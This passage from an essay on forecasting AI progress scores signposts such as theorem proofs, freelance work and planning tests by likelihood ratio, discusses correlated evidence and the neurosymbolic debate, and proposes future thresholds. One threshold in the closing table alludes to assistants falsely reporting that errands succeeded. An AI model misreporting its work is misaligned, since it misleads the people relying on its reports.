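| Robots finish over half their chores in unfamiliar homes | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Planning survives random names | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Scores on unfamiliar games go from under 1% to over 60% in six months | 10 | 3 | 2 |
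| AI proves major open theorems | 20 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accepted freelance projects rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | 15 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks stays flat for half a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first column has the largest numbers because the prediction of a plateau was the boldest. Someone who read GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling should have given the jump in freelance projects perhaps a 2% chance. A proponent might have given it 30%, so the ratio is 15.

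The theorems show that a result can surprise nearly everyone and still help distinguish the two sides. The median forecast from over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, and many proponents would have been doubtful too. But if proponents gave it a 20% chance by late 2026 and a believer in a plateau gave it 1%, the result was 20 times as likely on the proponents' view. Smaller successes also impressed people who had made no forecast. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who said that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

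Ruthenis's predictions are the basis for much of the middle column. Success at planning counts only slightly against his view, because he expected reliable tools in fixed settings. Success at games with unknown rules counts against it more strongly, as does success at freelance projects that a person has to accept. The theorems are hard to score. Software can check a proof, which fits his view, but he also thought that models could solve only problems very close to their training data. He explicitly left open what would follow if AI "solved" mathematics, so his ratio should be less severe than that of someone who ruled it out.

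The last column is close to 1 throughout because each puzzle, proof or freelance project starts afresh, so none of these results tests whether a system keeps what it learns. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discuss Steven Byrnes's argument that a system that learned by imitating people can't become a continual learner. One replies that models now learn in other ways too, mainly by reinforcement. Another notes that Byrnes also doubts that this later training could be modified to produce a continual learner. The lack of a continual learner so far is weak evidence for Byrnes's argument because, as one commenter points out, companies that replace their models every couple of months have little reason to build one.

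### When several successes share a cause

If five independent signposts each favor the proponents with a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243. A reader who gave the proponents a 20% chance of being right should raise that to about 98%. If all five signposts have the same cause, she should end up nearer 43%, as she would after a single signpost with a ratio of 3.

Suppose the cause is that reinforcement learning works very well on checkable tasks. Proponents give this a 90% chance and skeptics 30%. If it is true, each of five tests, say in math, coding, planning, puzzles and games, succeeds 95% of the time under either view. If it is false, each succeeds 5% of the time. One success then has a ratio of

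(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 2.7

and five successes have a ratio of

(0.9 × 0.95⁵ + 0.1 × 0.05⁵) / (0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.05⁵) ≈ 3.0

The last four successes barely raise the ratio. A hundred more wouldn't raise it above 3, because they would only confirm the cause, which skeptics had already given a 30% chance.

Multiplying the ratios in each column of the table gives about 22,000, 25 and 2.6. But planning, games and theorems all reward the kind of skill that reinforcement learning can train when software can check the answer. Counting those three rows as one, and keeping only the largest of their ratios in each column, reduces the products to about 730, 5.5 and 1.7. This correction is crude and may be too small, since some of the same training probably helped with the freelance projects.

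Nobody seems to have measured how strongly these signposts depend on one another. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know how correlated their questions were, so they can't tell how much people would change their views if several resolved the same way. Forecasters could find out by asking for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that agents succeed at remote work if they have already mastered ARC-AGI-3. If skeptics and proponents gave nearly the same answer, success at remote work would add little evidence beyond what mastery of ARC-AGI-3 had already provided.

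### Who gets the credit when a model uses tools?

When a model succeeds with a proof checker, a search program or an elaborate harness, both sides can claim the result. Marcus has long advocated such hybrids, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counted any language model that runs Python code as an example. He cited results from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, in which symbolic tools raised scores dramatically while extra training compute brought diminishing returns. He also counts Claude Code, citing a 3,167-line component in its leaked source code that he describes as largely one big if-then structure, with 486 branch points.

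Marcus had already written in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many. The same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared combining it with other methods to adding electricity to a gas engine instead of building an electric car.

An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* argued that if a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, the big AI companies have been "winning" by Marcus's method since 2022, and called the essay a surrender. Another defended Marcus, saying that leading researchers had long dismissed the need for such tools. The dispute is hard to settle partly because, as Scientific American notes, the definition of neurosymbolic AI is blurry. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that the whole argument is a distraction and that she will use anything that makes her robots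 better.

Better performance with tools does little to separate Marcus from a proponent who expects language models with tools to go far. Marcus expects hybrids to beat pure networks, so both predict the improvement, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. On the Tower of Hanoi, for example, Marcus treats failure without code as evidence against language models and success with code as evidence for hybrids, so neither outcome can count against his view.

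The two sides can avoid most of this by agreeing on the allowed components before the test. They would specify the tools, the budget, who may write the harness, and whether the harness may contain knowledge of the task. Then they would run an older and a newer model, each with and without the disputed component.

ARC Prize's results come close to this design. On the same plain harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points that the harness can't explain. OpenAI's memory features added another 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort. This split between the model and the memory features is rough, because a score can't go above 100% and the features might have helped Sol by a different amount. The test also can't separate the effect of scaling from that of other changes inside the model.

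The same method could test Marcus's claim that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". Someone could keep the program fixed and swap in models of different sizes, trained the same way. If a much smaller model did nearly as well, he would be largely right.

Marcus also set a more demanding standard in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he praised a purpose-built hybrid but said he wanted a general system that could work out what each situation required. Five months later, Astra wrote its own notation and tools for games it had never seen. That meets part of the standard, though only within single games.

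### Changing the test or the date afterwards

Each side accuses the other of redefining AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say proponents weakened the term by equating it with benchmark scores or economically useful work. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says people raised the standard to "at least human-level" because they expected AGI to be more exciting than a language model. Both have probably happened, since different people use the term for different purposes.

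Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that general intelligence would presumably bring strong benchmark results, but that strong results don't prove general intelligence. This is logically correct, though high scores can still be evidence. If a low score would make AGI less likely, a high score has to make it at least slightly more likely.

Skeptics who raise their standards after an AI success can defend themselves by showing that they wrote down the stricter standard before it. Thomas Wolf can do this for his demand that AI ask new questions.

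Proponents more often change their dates, as the *AI 2027* group and Musk have. Moving a date after a disappointment is reasonable, but a forecaster who accepts no loss of credibility for it makes the original date meaningless.

Forecast dates can also move earlier without new evidence. Ajeya Cotra moved her influential forecast, originally centered on the 2050s, to an earlier date. She attributed the change mainly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects social pressure, because she and another forecaster both moved in the same direction as the general mood. Someone replied that her original model depended on the only study of algorithmic progress then available, which left little room to adjust the answer. The commenter answered that her update changed about five things, so there was room. This exchange can't settle her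 motives, but her change of mind is weaker evidence for other people than one prompted by a result they can examine, such as Chollet's after ARC-AGI-3.

### What would still separate them

A good remaining signpost needs a date at which the two sides expect different results. For ordinary errands, that date is in the early 2030s, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents to keep mishandling bookings for much longer than *AI 2027* did. For the effects of automating AI research, the date is sooner.

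Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks was about 15 minutes in mid-2026. Reaching four hours by the end of 2028 would take four doublings in a little over two years, or one about every six months. That is slower than METR's recent trend, so proponents should be willing to accept this target. Skeptics have a reason to bet against it because Naam's trend line is flat.

A test of learning on the job should also limit how many examples the agent gets. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task a person learns in five to ten. The agent might improve, but no employer would have the patience to train it.

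One candidate for running the tests is CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to test AI regularly on long, real-world tasks, with collaborators from government, academia and nonprofits.

The thresholds below are proposals, and the chances are illustrations that each side would want to adjust before the deadline. The first percentage in each pair is the chance if proponents are right, and the second is the chance if skeptics are right.

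| Observation and threshold | By the end of | Chances | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model solves at least 90% as many planning tasks with newly invented rules and random names as familiar tasks of equal difficulty | 2027 | 80%, 40% | 2 | 0.3 |
| The 80% horizon on a fixed sample of one company's real research tasks reaches four hours | 2028 | 60%, 15% | 4 | 0.5 |
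| Over three months, an agent gains at least two-thirds as much from experience as new employees given the same examples, without retraining by its developer | 2028 | 40%, 10% | 4 | 0.7 |
| Outside evaluators find that AI has made one company's AI research at least five times as fast overall | 2029 | 40%, 5% | 8 | 0.6 |
| Independent laboratories confirm three important findings in natural science for which AI chose the question and designed the experiments | 2030 | 40%, 10% | 4 | 0.7 |
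| An assistant completes 99 of 100 varied errands on ordinary websites, with no human help and no false report of success | 2032 | 60%, 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
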